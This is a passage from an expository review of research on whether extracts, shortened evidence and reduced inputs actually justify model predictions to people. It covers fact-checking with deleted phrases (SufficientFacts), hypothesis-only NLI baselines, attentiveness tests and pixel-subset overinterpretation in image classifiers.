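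On short English film-review sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse, and was highest for types with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime. On claims about climate change, it was only 0.12 to 0.24. Pairs of human annotators also agreed little on these claims, with an average kappa of 0.36, so a low kappa against their choices is weak evidence that a model's choices were poor.

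Overlap with human choices also does not show whether people would judge that an extract supports a label, because two people may justify the same label with different sentences, and either sentence might convince a third reader. Brandl and Eberle did not ask anyone to label the texts from the extracts alone. They found that heatmap methods often gave the most importance to formatting, such as the hidden marker at the start of a prompt. A reader given only those items would have no basis for choosing a label, whereas the models' own rationales at least consisted of readable evidence.

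Length can also distort comparisons of overlap. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) compared passages that language models marked as relevant to a search query with passages marked by people. A smaller model tended to highlight too much, which raised its recall, the share of the human-marked text that it found. A model that highlighted the whole document would have perfect recall. In tests with readers, random controls of equal length address the same problem.

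Rationales can help people check a system's answers. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), a question-answering system trained with the help of a large language model showed raters the text behind its answers. Raters without this text took a median of 322 seconds per task. Raters were about 21 seconds faster with plain extracts and about 36 seconds faster with extracts that included clarifying notes. Both kinds of extract also made raters more accurate, and the effect of plain extracts was equivalent to raising accuracy from 70% to about 75%.

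Some recent studies replace human readers with language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted how another model would answer a changed version of a question. Among explanations based on importance scores, the most influential whole sentence helped most, and rewriting the evidence as fluent prose helped very little. The result for sentences resembles the human preference for them on harder tasks but can't confirm it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily mean the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as language models, but gave them explanations in the model's own words instead of extracts from the input.

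## Fact-checking evidence with phrases removed

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed whole phrases or sentences from evidence and asked people whether the rest was still enough to check a claim. The remaining text stayed grammatical, unlike the fragments that input reduction leaves. People could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, whereas crowd workers who read extracts from film reviews had to pick a label even when the extract supported neither. When three fact-checking models all still predicted a verdict, people judged the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases. When all three models predicted that information was missing, people agreed in 972 of 1,000.

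### Removing text without breaking the sentence

The researchers used software that labels parts of speech and sentence structure to find text that a writer could have left out. They then removed either a full sentence or one of seven kinds of phrase from FEVER examples.

| Type of text | Claim | Removable text in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The Endless River is by a band formed in 1967 | the sentence dating Pink Floyd to 1965 |
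| Prepositional phrase | Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005 | "in 1935" |
| Noun modifier | Vedam is a drama film | "drama" |
| Adjective | Christa McAuliffe taught social studies | "social" |
| Adverb | Richard Rutowski heavily revised a screenplay | "heavily" |
| Number | Efraim Diveroli got a federal prison sentence | "four", from "four years" |
| Part of a date | Colombiana came out on 1 October 2001 | "2011" |
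| Subordinate clause | North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978 | "which existed from 1945 to 1976" |

Only some of these deletions matter. Without "2011", nothing in the date contradicts the claim about Colombiana. The evidence still shows that Diveroli went to federal prison when "four" is removed.

The shortened evidence reads almost like ordinary text, so a model's mistakes on it are harder to attribute to out-of-distribution input than its mistakes on a question reduced to "did". The deletions are also much smaller than in the 2018 experiment, and they test whether a model's output changes when one particular fact is removed.

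### One claim from evidence to verdict

One FEVER claim is that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album Unison. According to the evidence, the album "was originally released on 2 April 1990 by Columbia Records", so the correct label is "refutes", and all three models chose it. The researchers then removed "by Columbia Records", leaving a release date but no company. All three models still gave a verdict, but the human annotators chose "not enough".

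Atanasova and colleagues list BERT's verdict on the shortened evidence as "supports", the opposite of its earlier, correct verdict. The shortened evidence was therefore not sufficient to preserve the model's prediction. They, however, count any verdict as a sign that the model treated the evidence as enough. The words "originally released" appear in both the claim and the evidence, and that overlap may have led BERT to predict "supports" once the contradicting company was removed.

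### Models, datasets and annotators

The three models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019. The researchers trained each of them on three datasets:

- FEVER, whose claims mostly need one sentence of evidence from Wikipedia.
- VitaminC, which pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, so that a small change in the evidence can reverse the verdict.
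- HoVer, whose claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles.

HoVer has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", and the second covers both refuted claims and missing evidence. A model trained on it cannot label missing information separately, so the researchers counted a prediction of "not supported" as detecting the missing information.

They used only claims that all three models had classified correctly with the complete evidence. After the deletions, they sorted the results into cases where all three models still gave a verdict, cases where all three predicted that information was missing, and cases where the models disagreed. They then took 200 cases of each kind for phrase deletions in each dataset and for sentence deletions in FEVER and HoVer. They deleted no sentences in VitaminC because its evidence is a single sentence. The resulting collection,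 SufficientFacts, has 3,000 cases in the paper's results, but the published version contains only 2,600 according to the *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, with 400 sentence deletions each for FEVER and HoVer instead of 600.

Three crowd workers judged the cases after passing a nine-question test, and the majority decided the label. They could answer that the remaining evidence was still enough because the removed text was irrelevant, still enough because the rest repeated the removed information, or not enough. They were instructed to ignore their own knowledge, which many workers had found hard in the qualifying test. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the original FEVER labels and 0.63 for HoVer.

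The annotators could see the removed words, marked in red. This probably made agreement easier, because they could compare the red phrase with the claim instead of working out what a gap had contained. Showing the removed words also changed the question slightly. The instructions define "not enough" as the case where the removed information is relevant and does not appear elsewhere, but evidence can lose a relevant fact and still be enough to support or refute the claim. Suppose the claim were that Atlantic released Unison in 1995. Deleting "by Columbia Records" would remove a relevant fact that appears nowhere else, but the 1990 date would still refute the claim. Annotators who followed the definition literally would have chosen "not enough" anyway. Most claims in these datasets probably depend on a single fact, so such cases should be rare, but the labels may slightly understate how often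 the remaining text was enough.

### Where the models and people disagreed

The table gives the number of cases, out of 200, in which people judged the shortened evidence insufficient.

| Dataset and deletion | All models gave a verdict | Models disagreed | All models found information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, sentence | 119 | 137 | 178 |
| FEVER, phrase | 51 | 156 | 200 |
| HoVer, sentence | 156 | 192 | 195 |
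| HoVer, phrase | 55 | 151 | 199 |
| VitaminC, phrase | 49 | 187 | 200 |
| Total out of 1,000 | 430 | 823 | 972 |

When all three models predicted that necessary information was missing, human judges almost always agreed. This is partly because the researchers chose claims that all three models had classified correctly with the full evidence. If all three then changed their prediction after a deletion, the deletion had probably removed something necessary.

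The models' verdicts were much less reliable. In 570 of the 1,000 cases where all three models still gave a verdict, people agreed that the evidence was enough, usually because the deleted text was irrelevant (524 cases) and occasionally because the remaining text repeated the deleted information (46). In the other 430, people thought the evidence no longer justified the models' verdict.

Most of those 430 cases come from deleted sentences. When all three models gave a verdict, people judged the evidence insufficient in 69% of cases with a deleted sentence but only 26% of those with a deleted phrase. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models are poor at combining facts from several sentences, which would explain why HoVer has the highest figure. Another reason for the gap between sentences and phrases is that the dataset's annotators had picked each sentence because it was needed to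 check the claim, while many phrases are incidental. Across the whole sample, people judged the evidence insufficient after 81% of sentence deletions and 69% of phrase deletions.

The researchers also describe missing phrases in VitaminC as the easiest gap for models to detect. But the three figures for phrases (49, 51 and 55 out of 200) are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

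### Why 43% is not a base rate

The 430 cases show that when all three fact-checking models gave a verdict, people thought the evidence insufficient 43% of the time. This is not the rate at which models overlook missing evidence, which would have to be calculated from all the cases that people judged insufficient. That rate depends on how often the models are unanimous, which the researchers fixed by taking equal numbers of each kind of case.

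The table applies the study's three rates (43.0%, 82.3% and 97.2%) to different mixtures of cases. The first two mixtures are invented.

| All models give a verdict | Models disagree | All find information missing | Share of real gaps that all three models miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 33.3% (the study) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 19% |

In the first row, out of 10,000 shortened texts, people would find 3,440 + 1,235 + 486 = 5,161 insufficient, and all three models would miss 3,440 of those. Atanasova and colleagues do not report how common each kind of case was before sampling, so the real share is unknown. The 43% also depends on the mixture of datasets and deletions, and would have been 26% if the researchers had deleted only phrases.

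The detection rates for different kinds of deletion are affected in the same way, so their ranking is more informative than their exact values. The models detected missing adverbs least often (21%), followed by missing subordinate clauses. They detected missing dates most often (63%), followed by missing numbers.

This order makes sense because a date or a number often appears in the claim itself, so its absence from the evidence leaves an obvious gap. Adverbs usually change a statement only by degree. Without "heavily", a reader can still learn from the evidence that Rutowski revised the screenplay of Natural Born Killers, and a lenient reader might accept that as support. Some of the models' misses on adverbs may therefore reflect a looser standard of proof rather than a failure to use the evidence.

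The models also differed in how readily they reported missing information. BERT detected the fewest real gaps but was also the least likely to report one that people did not see, while ALBERT ranked highest on both measures. Part of ALBERT's advantage at detecting gaps therefore comes from abstaining more often rather than from better judgement.

### Patterns in the claims or remembered facts

Atanasova and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might still give a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. It may have learned which kinds of claim tend to be true or false in the dataset, or it may remember the relevant fact from pretraining. In either case it could answer without reading the evidence, so the researchers tested the models on the claims alone.

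With no evidence, BERT still gave a verdict for 36% of the HoVer claims, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, each model did so for less than 4% of the claims. Yet all three models had missed a real gap in the evidence in 14% of the FEVER cases and 8% of the VitaminC cases. Claims that the models could judge without evidence therefore explain less than a third of these shared misses on FEVER and at most about half on VitaminC.

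The test cannot distinguish the two suggested causes, because either could lead a model to give a verdict from the claim alone. For example, RoBERTa labelled "The Times is a website" as refuted with no evidence. The researchers assume that it used knowledge from its training, perhaps that The Times is a newspaper. It could equally have learned that FEVER's short "X is a Y" claims are often false. The researchers did not test the models on claims about invented people and places, which would help separate the two causes because the training data would contain no facts about them.

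Word overlap is a third possibility, and it fits the Unison example better. In FEVER, evidence shares 69% of its words with the claim when it supports the claim, 59% when it refutes it and 54% when there is not enough information, so a model could learn to treat overlap as a sign of support. On both FEVER and HoVer, the texts that ordinary models marked as missing information overlapped less with the claim than the texts that retrained models marked this way, as we would expect if the ordinary models used this shortcut.

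Remembered facts probably matter more for recent language models. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without evidence, and it gave a verdict on about half of them. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also reports that language models can settle many claims from stored knowledge. But a verdict without evidence doesn't prove that the model remembered the fact, because it can also guess from how the claim sounds.

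### Training models to notice the gap

The researchers also used deletions to make new training examples. For each claim with a verdict, they removed a sentence or phrase from the evidence and kept the result as an example of insufficient evidence only if the two models not currently in training both classified the remaining evidence as insufficient. This avoids paying annotators, and the 972 out of 1,000 result suggests that such labels are mostly right. They also took a distractor sentence from the same article that shared many words with the claim but did not show whether it was true. They used this sentence alone as another example of insufficient evidence, and added it to the complete evidence to make an example whose label should stay the same.

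Two methods used these examples. Data augmentation added them to the training set with the appropriate labels. Contrastive learning moved the model's internal representation of the complete evidence closer to that of the version with the extra sentence and further from those of the insufficient versions. Both methods try to separate deletions that matter from changes that do not, whereas the entropy fine-tuning of 2018 rewarded uncertainty on every fragment.

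The table shows macro F1 scores, averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | SufficientFacts, ordinary training | Contrastive learning | Data augmentation | Original test set, ordinary training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 60.5 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| HoVer | 63.1 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| VitaminC | 64.7 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 83.5 | 84.3 |

The largest gain for a single model was 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer (the paper's abstract gives 17.8). Performance with complete evidence also improved slightly, so the models did not become better at recognising missing evidence by abstaining on everything. After retraining, they gave a verdict from the claim alone in fewer than 1% of cases.

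Some errors remained after training. According to one HoVer claim, Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920 developed the Bragg–Gray cavity theory. The remaining evidence showed only that William Henry Bragg had received a knighthood, but RoBERTa predicted "supports" before and after both kinds of training. This weakness of the method is predictable because a deletion becomes a training example only if two models already detect the missing information.

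In another test, the researchers replaced the evidence with a passage about a different claim that had some of the same words. Even ordinary models classified this as insufficient 70% to 98% of the time. Retraining usually helped, raising RoBERTa from 79% to almost 100% on HoVer, but data augmentation lowered ALBERT from 81% to 76% on VitaminC.

Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *COMMUNITYNOTES*, later fine-tuned several models on the human labels in SufficientFacts, and the best reached an F1 of 0.908 on the "not enough information" label. People gave that label to 74% of the 3,000 cases, so if the test data had the same proportion, a program that always answered "not enough information" would already score 0.85. Xing and colleagues also tested models trained only to predict whether users of X would find a fact-checking note helpful. The best of these scored 0.808, which is below that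 baseline.

For large language models, *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) proposes a similar remedy. Each training example appears once with complete evidence and once without the supporting sentences. Training penalises the model for keeping its verdict in the second version. The rest of the document stays in place, so the model cannot rely on blank evidence to detect the change.

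### How datasets teach "not enough information"

Builders of fact-checking datasets must choose what evidence to show with claims labelled "not enough information". If they leave the evidence blank, a model can learn to spot the blank instead of learning to judge evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared five choices using SciFact, a set of scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence. They changed only the evidence for the "not enough information" examples and kept the supported and refuted examples comparable.

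They then tested the trained models on 54 difficult examples in which the evidence was about the right subject but did not settle the claim. Two people had confirmed that the evidence in each example was insufficient. The results are for the language model DeBERTa.

| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Difficult examples recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| An empty marker | 0 |
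| Irrelevant sentences from predictable positions | 0 |
| Passages on unrelated subjects | 22 |
| Passages with similar wording that do not settle the claim | 69 |
| Other text from papers cited for the claim | 68 |
| A balanced mixture of all five | 92 |

The model trained with empty markers had an F1 of 1.000 when the test examples also used empty markers. Two other models showed the same pattern, and it held in all 15 training runs. On the difficult examples, the DeBERTa version gave the "not enough information" label an average probability of 0.013. It was therefore confident in verdicts that the evidence could not support, even though it had used that label perfectly in the easy test.

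A general language model can also pick up this habit. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the difficult examples, partly because it overused the label "not enough information", giving it for 45% of its answers when 34.5% would have been correct. After fine-tuning with empty markers, it recognised about 1%. After fine-tuning with the mixture, it recognised 86% and used the label about as often as it should.

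These results also make the claim-only test from 2022 harder to interpret. A model that has learned to associate blank evidence with "not enough information" will abstain when it sees a claim alone, even if it normally relies on patterns in the claim or on remembered facts. The figures below 4% on FEVER and VitaminC could therefore understate how much models rely on either.

Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 difficult examples that a program had selected as having insufficient evidence. In 27 of them, people found the evidence sufficient to support or refute the claim. Without that check, a correct verdict would have been counted as an error in about one example in nine. The two annotators agreed in 95% of cases on whether the evidence was insufficient, but when both found it insufficient, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 55% of the time.

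### Abstaining when the evidence is complete

In the 2022 study, models rarely judged evidence insufficient when people considered it sufficient, but that finding does not carry over to a current system that has to find its own evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. They first let the system search only small collections of passages that human annotators had selected. It wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite verdict, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence in its input.

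In 18 of the 33 cases, the model gave a verdict, but automatic checks replaced it. One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, yet its final answer was "supported". The checks found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". In the other 15, the model itself abstained, sometimes because it applied a stricter standard than the annotators. For example, it did not accept that calling Conquest of the Planet of the Apes a science-fiction film refutes the claim that it is a horror film. Many people would agree with the model, since a film can be both. FEVER's own guidelines apply the same reasoning to Shakira's citizenship.

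The opposite error became common when the system could search all of Wikipedia. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it got 51 wrong, and in 48 of those it gave a definite verdict. With the small collections, it had got only 16 wrong. Those collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, and the system got only one of those wrong. Like the models trained on empty markers, it abstained reliably when it had no relevant text, but often gave a verdict when it found related text. Some of the 48 verdicts may still be correct, because searching all of Wikipedia can find evidence that the original annotators never saw.

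## Leftover patterns that models can use and people cannot see

A model that stays confident about a fragment that means nothing to people may be overconfident, but the fragment may also contain a pattern that does predict the label in that dataset. Researchers can check for such patterns by training a new model on these fragments alone and testing it on new examples. Models trained this way do far better than chance on text and images, so the patterns exist. It is harder to find out whether ordinary models rely on them. In the image experiments, the choice of which pixels to keep may also reveal the label.

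### Entailment without the premise

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of each input. For textual entailment, that part is usually the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "The woman is sleeping" is true without the premise, so a hypothesis-only model should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which would be right 34.28% of the time on SNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained one that was right 69.00% of the time. The best system of the time, which used both sentences, scored 89.3%.

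Overconfidence cannot explain this result. A lone hypothesis is normal input for a model trained only on hypotheses, and confidence alone does not produce correct answers on new examples.

The pattern comes from the way Bowman and colleagues collected SNLI. They showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Suppose the caption is "A woman plays the violin in a park". A worker in a hurry might write "A woman is playing an instrument" for entailment, "A tall woman is playing for her mom's birthday" for neutral, and "The woman is sleeping" for contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tend to use more general words, neutral ones add details that the caption doesn't mention, and contradictions often stop whatever the person was doing. Poliak and colleagues measured such habits by counting how often each word occurred with each label:

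p(label | word) = occurrences of the word with that label / all occurrences of the word

| Word in the hypothesis | Most common label | Share with that label (%) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrument | entailment | 90 | 20 |
| tall | neutral | 93 | 44 |
| birthday | neutral | 85 | 20 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88 | 108 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 100 | 52 |
| cat | contradiction | 84 | 49 |

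None of these words is common enough to account for the 69% by itself, so the model must have combined many such clues. People who judge one example at a time cannot notice them, because the link between "cat" and contradiction appears only when someone counts the labels of all the examples that contain the word.

In the 2018 experiment, a careful reader would have labelled the fragment "sleeping" a contradiction because of its premise, but a model that ignored the premise would have given it the same label. So people and a model that agree on a fragment's label may have reached it in different ways.

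Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model did better than always choosing the most common label on six. The gains over this baseline were largest where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. Accuracy doubled on SNLI and rose by more than half on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises. Some of the other patterns are visible to people but are poor reasons for a label. The hypotheses in FN+ were made by automatically replacing a word with a supposed paraphrase, which often produces bad grammar. Among sampled hypotheses that were entailed, 88% of those the model labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it labelled incorrectly. Among those that were not entailed, the figures were 20% and 38%. The model seems to have used good grammar as a sign of entailment.

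### Does a model with both sentences take the shortcut?

A hypothesis-only model shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences may not use it. Running that second model on the hypothesis alone, as Atanasova and colleagues did with claims, would not show whether it uses the shortcut, because the missing premise could itself affect the prediction. The alternative is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise.

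Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this by hand. They picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicted it by placing the girl in a lush green field, so they moved her to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new correct label, with 50 examples for each combination.

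| Original label | Changed to entailment (%) | Changed to neutral (%) | Changed to contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 91% on the regular test set. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old label and been wrong nearly every time. Some of the 18-point drop probably comes from debatable examples. One researcher edited the premises, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended label. Their kappa of 0.78 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of examples.

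Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% when a neutral example became an entailment, a gap too large for the 14-point margin of error to explain. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, such as a reason or a birthday. The model may have learned to answer "neutral" when a hypothesis contains such details, even if the new premise confirms them. In the text, the researchers conclude more cautiously than in their title that the model overcame the shortcut "in many, but not all, cases".

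Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea to test many more models. They replaced each premise with a random premise from another example. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Their score, attentiveness, is the share of such answers that change. For other tasks they used the nearest equivalent of "neutral", such as "no answer".

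| Dataset | Answers that changed, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 97–100 |
| MultiNLI (entailment, three labels) | 47–82 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 79–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (with unanswerable questions) | 98–99.5 |
| VQA 2.0, image replaced | 64–65 |
| VQA 2.0, question replaced | 89–90 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on partial inputs depends mainly on the data. The spread on MultiNLI is a little misleading, since the model at 47% had barely learned the task. It scored 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% when trained on hypotheses alone. The next lowest model scored 64%. On VQA, the unchanged answer was correct in 4 of the 25 image swaps that the researchers checked, because the answer to a question like "Is there a dog?" can be "no" for both pictures.

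The two studies report similar numbers where they can be compared, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. When Srikanth and Rudinger made "neutral" the correct label, RoBERTa-base gave it 76% to 78% of the time. In the later study, by Elazar and colleagues, the same type of model changed its answer on 73% of the MultiNLI pairs. In both studies, the model usually responded to the premise but kept an unsupported label about a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies used different datasets and only the first selected examples with a likely shortcut. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because only 70% of its random pairs were actually neutral. Many of its captions mention a man or a woman, so two unrelated sentences often seem to describe the same person.

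A model can get a high attentiveness score without reading the premise well. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could score almost perfectly just by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs share few. For the same reason, the high scores on SQuAD 2.0 are weak evidence that a model needs the details of the passage.

They also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt. With nine examples instead of none, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%. They suspect it had memorised part of the dataset. Another possible reason is that without examples it answered "neutral" too often, which would raise its attentiveness even if it made little use of the premise.

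Adding randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the training data raised the attentiveness of another model, T5-large, from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy on normal examples. Evidently the model could already recognise unrelated premises, but its training had not required this because SNLI-style data seldom includes them. The test pairs were made the same way as the new training pairs, so the result does not show that the model would detect smaller gaps in the evidence.

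### Patterns that need both parts

If a partial-input baseline does no better than chance, the dataset may still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one at the start of each premise and one at the start of each hypothesis. Together the two words determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
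|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so a model given only one of the sentences can't use its code word to predict the label. Given both sentences, a model can label every example correctly from the two code words, without understanding either sentence.

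The researchers then looked for a natural pattern of this kind. A BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. A second model, which was also given the last noun of the premise, scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. For instance, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the second model correctly predicted a contradiction. In similar training examples, children in front of cameras are usually smiling, which may explain the prediction.

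Feng and colleagues say in this 2019 paper that the extra noun appears useless to humans, but they did not test this on people. Someone who had to guess might think a boy facing a camera is more likely to smile than cry. Another of their examples pairs the noun "train" with a hypothesis about a boy playing with toys, and that noun does give a reader some support for "entailment".

Input reduction on SNLI left the premise intact, so the fragments could contain patterns of this kind as well as give-away words. A hypothesis-only baseline would detect only the give-away words.

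### Five per cent of the pixels

The most complete test is in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which tried similar subsets of image pixels on people, on trained networks and on newly trained ones. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and ship. As in input reduction, they repeatedly removed the least important pixel, but they continued until the whole image was masked. The reduced input was the last 5% of pixels removed, about 51 of 1,024. They use "overinterpretation" to mean that a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

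Four people classified 100 of these reduced images and were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy was 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. The table gives the networks' accuracy. The retrained networks were trained on reduced images and then classified test images reduced in the same way.

| Network | Full images (%) | Own choice of 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on own choice | Retrained on random 5% |
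|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

As with reduced text, a network's scores of about 93% to 95% on pixels selected using that network are weak evidence of a real pattern, because the procedure was designed to preserve those scores. When images were reduced to the pixels selected using ResNet18, a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start classified only 25.8% correctly, ResNet20 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. By contrast, a second model gave the same label to 81.3% of the reduced SNLI hypotheses.

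The poor transfer suggests that each trained network responds to its own patterns, but it doesn't prove that the pixels lack information for the others. None of these networks had trained on images that were 95% blank. With random pixels, they did no better than guessing. Newly trained networks classified about half of such images correctly, so the pixels contained information that the original networks could not use.

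Retraining on the reduced images removes this problem because they are no longer unfamiliar. The retrained networks did nearly as well on test images as networks given complete images. Overconfidence cannot produce that accuracy, so the chosen pixels must carry a signal that holds beyond the training images. Carter and colleagues also corrected the original networks' confidence with temperature scaling. ResNet20 then needed 2.9% of an image to reach 99% confidence, up from 2.4%, which is still far too little for people to recognise the image.

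The human score of 19.2% is above chance, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The researchers suggest that people used colours, since blue may be sky and so indicate an airplane or a bird. The comparison with retrained networks is uneven, because the networks were trained on 50,000 labelled reduced images and the people had seen no training images. People might improve with practice. The test therefore measures what the pixels mean to an ordinary viewer, which is what matters for human-judged support, rather than the most a person could learn from them.

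Retraining also does not show how much the original network relies on these pixels when it has the whole image. They are sufficient for the model, but other pixels may be too. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the procedure often removed the pixels with the highest importance scores first, because the network could stay confident without them. For one picture of a pizza, it kept mainly the edge of the plate and the table. The network could identify the pizza from these, but it might have identified it equally well from the pizza alone.

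### When the choice of pixels gives away the label

Another possible explanation for the retrained networks' success is that the choice of pixels reveals the label, as FRESH's choice of words could. Suppose a program recognises handwritten digits and keeps one pixel from each image, choosing the first pixel of the top row for a 1, the second for a 2, and so on. Another program could learn to identify the digit from that pixel's position, even if the pixel is always blank.

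*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network trained to select parts of an input can classify the input itself and pass on the result through its choice of parts. The paper tested L2X, the method that Chen and colleagues had used to pick ten words from film reviews. L2X trains two networks together, one that selects parts of the input and one that predicts the label from them. With one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, it reached 96.0% accuracy. The paper also proves that if such a method penalises every extra feature, it does best by selecting at most one, provided that the full input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels.

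Retraining a network on the selected pixels does not expose the code, because the new network can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on random subsets of pixels, keeping each pixel with probability one half. These subsets don't depend on the image, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. EVAL-X then classified images from the pixels that each method had selected. L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance level. The researchers' own method, REAL-X, whose predicting network also trains on random subsets, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

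Two radiologists looked at the parts that four methods had selected from each of 50 chest X-rays and ranked the methods by whether those parts gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, close to the best possible, and L2X came last with 3.57. Yet L2X's own predicting network was right on 75.0% of the images, almost as often as a network given the whole X-ray (78.0%). EVAL-X, given the same L2X selections, was right on 54.0%, close to chance for two classes. L2X's network had used information that the radiologists could not see because it was not in the visible parts of the image.

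Carter and colleagues did not train the selection and the prediction together, so training did not reward encoding the class in the choice of pixels. They also selected pixels using the predicted class instead of the correct one, to avoid revealing the correct class of misclassified images. But the selection still depends on the network's prediction, which is correct for more than 90% of test images. Their results for networks retrained on each other's selected pixels suggest that the selection does reveal the prediction.

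| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images (%) | ResNet20 retrained on them | ResNet18 retrained on them | VGG16 retrained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. ResNet20 scores 92.52% with complete images but 94.88% with only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. Those pixels cannot contain more information than the whole image, so the improvement presumably comes from ResNet18's selection. Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence of a signal that any architecture can use. That is true in a sense, but part of the signal may be ResNet18's predicted label, conveyed by its choice of pixels.

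The selected pixels could reveal the predicted label through their positions, as in the digit example, or through their colours. If a photograph contains both blue and brown areas and the network predicts "airplane", the procedure may keep only blue pixels. All of these pixels come from the image, but the selection leaves out all evidence for other classes.

The results on random subsets partly answer this objection. Random subsets cannot contain a code, so the 50% to 54% accuracy of networks trained on them must come from the pixels themselves. This is the study's clearest evidence that networks can learn from a few scattered pixels. The chosen pixels add about 40 points more, which could come from more informative pixels, a code or both. Testing networks on the chosen subsets after training them on random ones, as EVAL-X does, would help to separate these explanations. Carter and colleagues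 report how networks trained on random subsets performed on random subsets and full images, but not on the chosen subsets.

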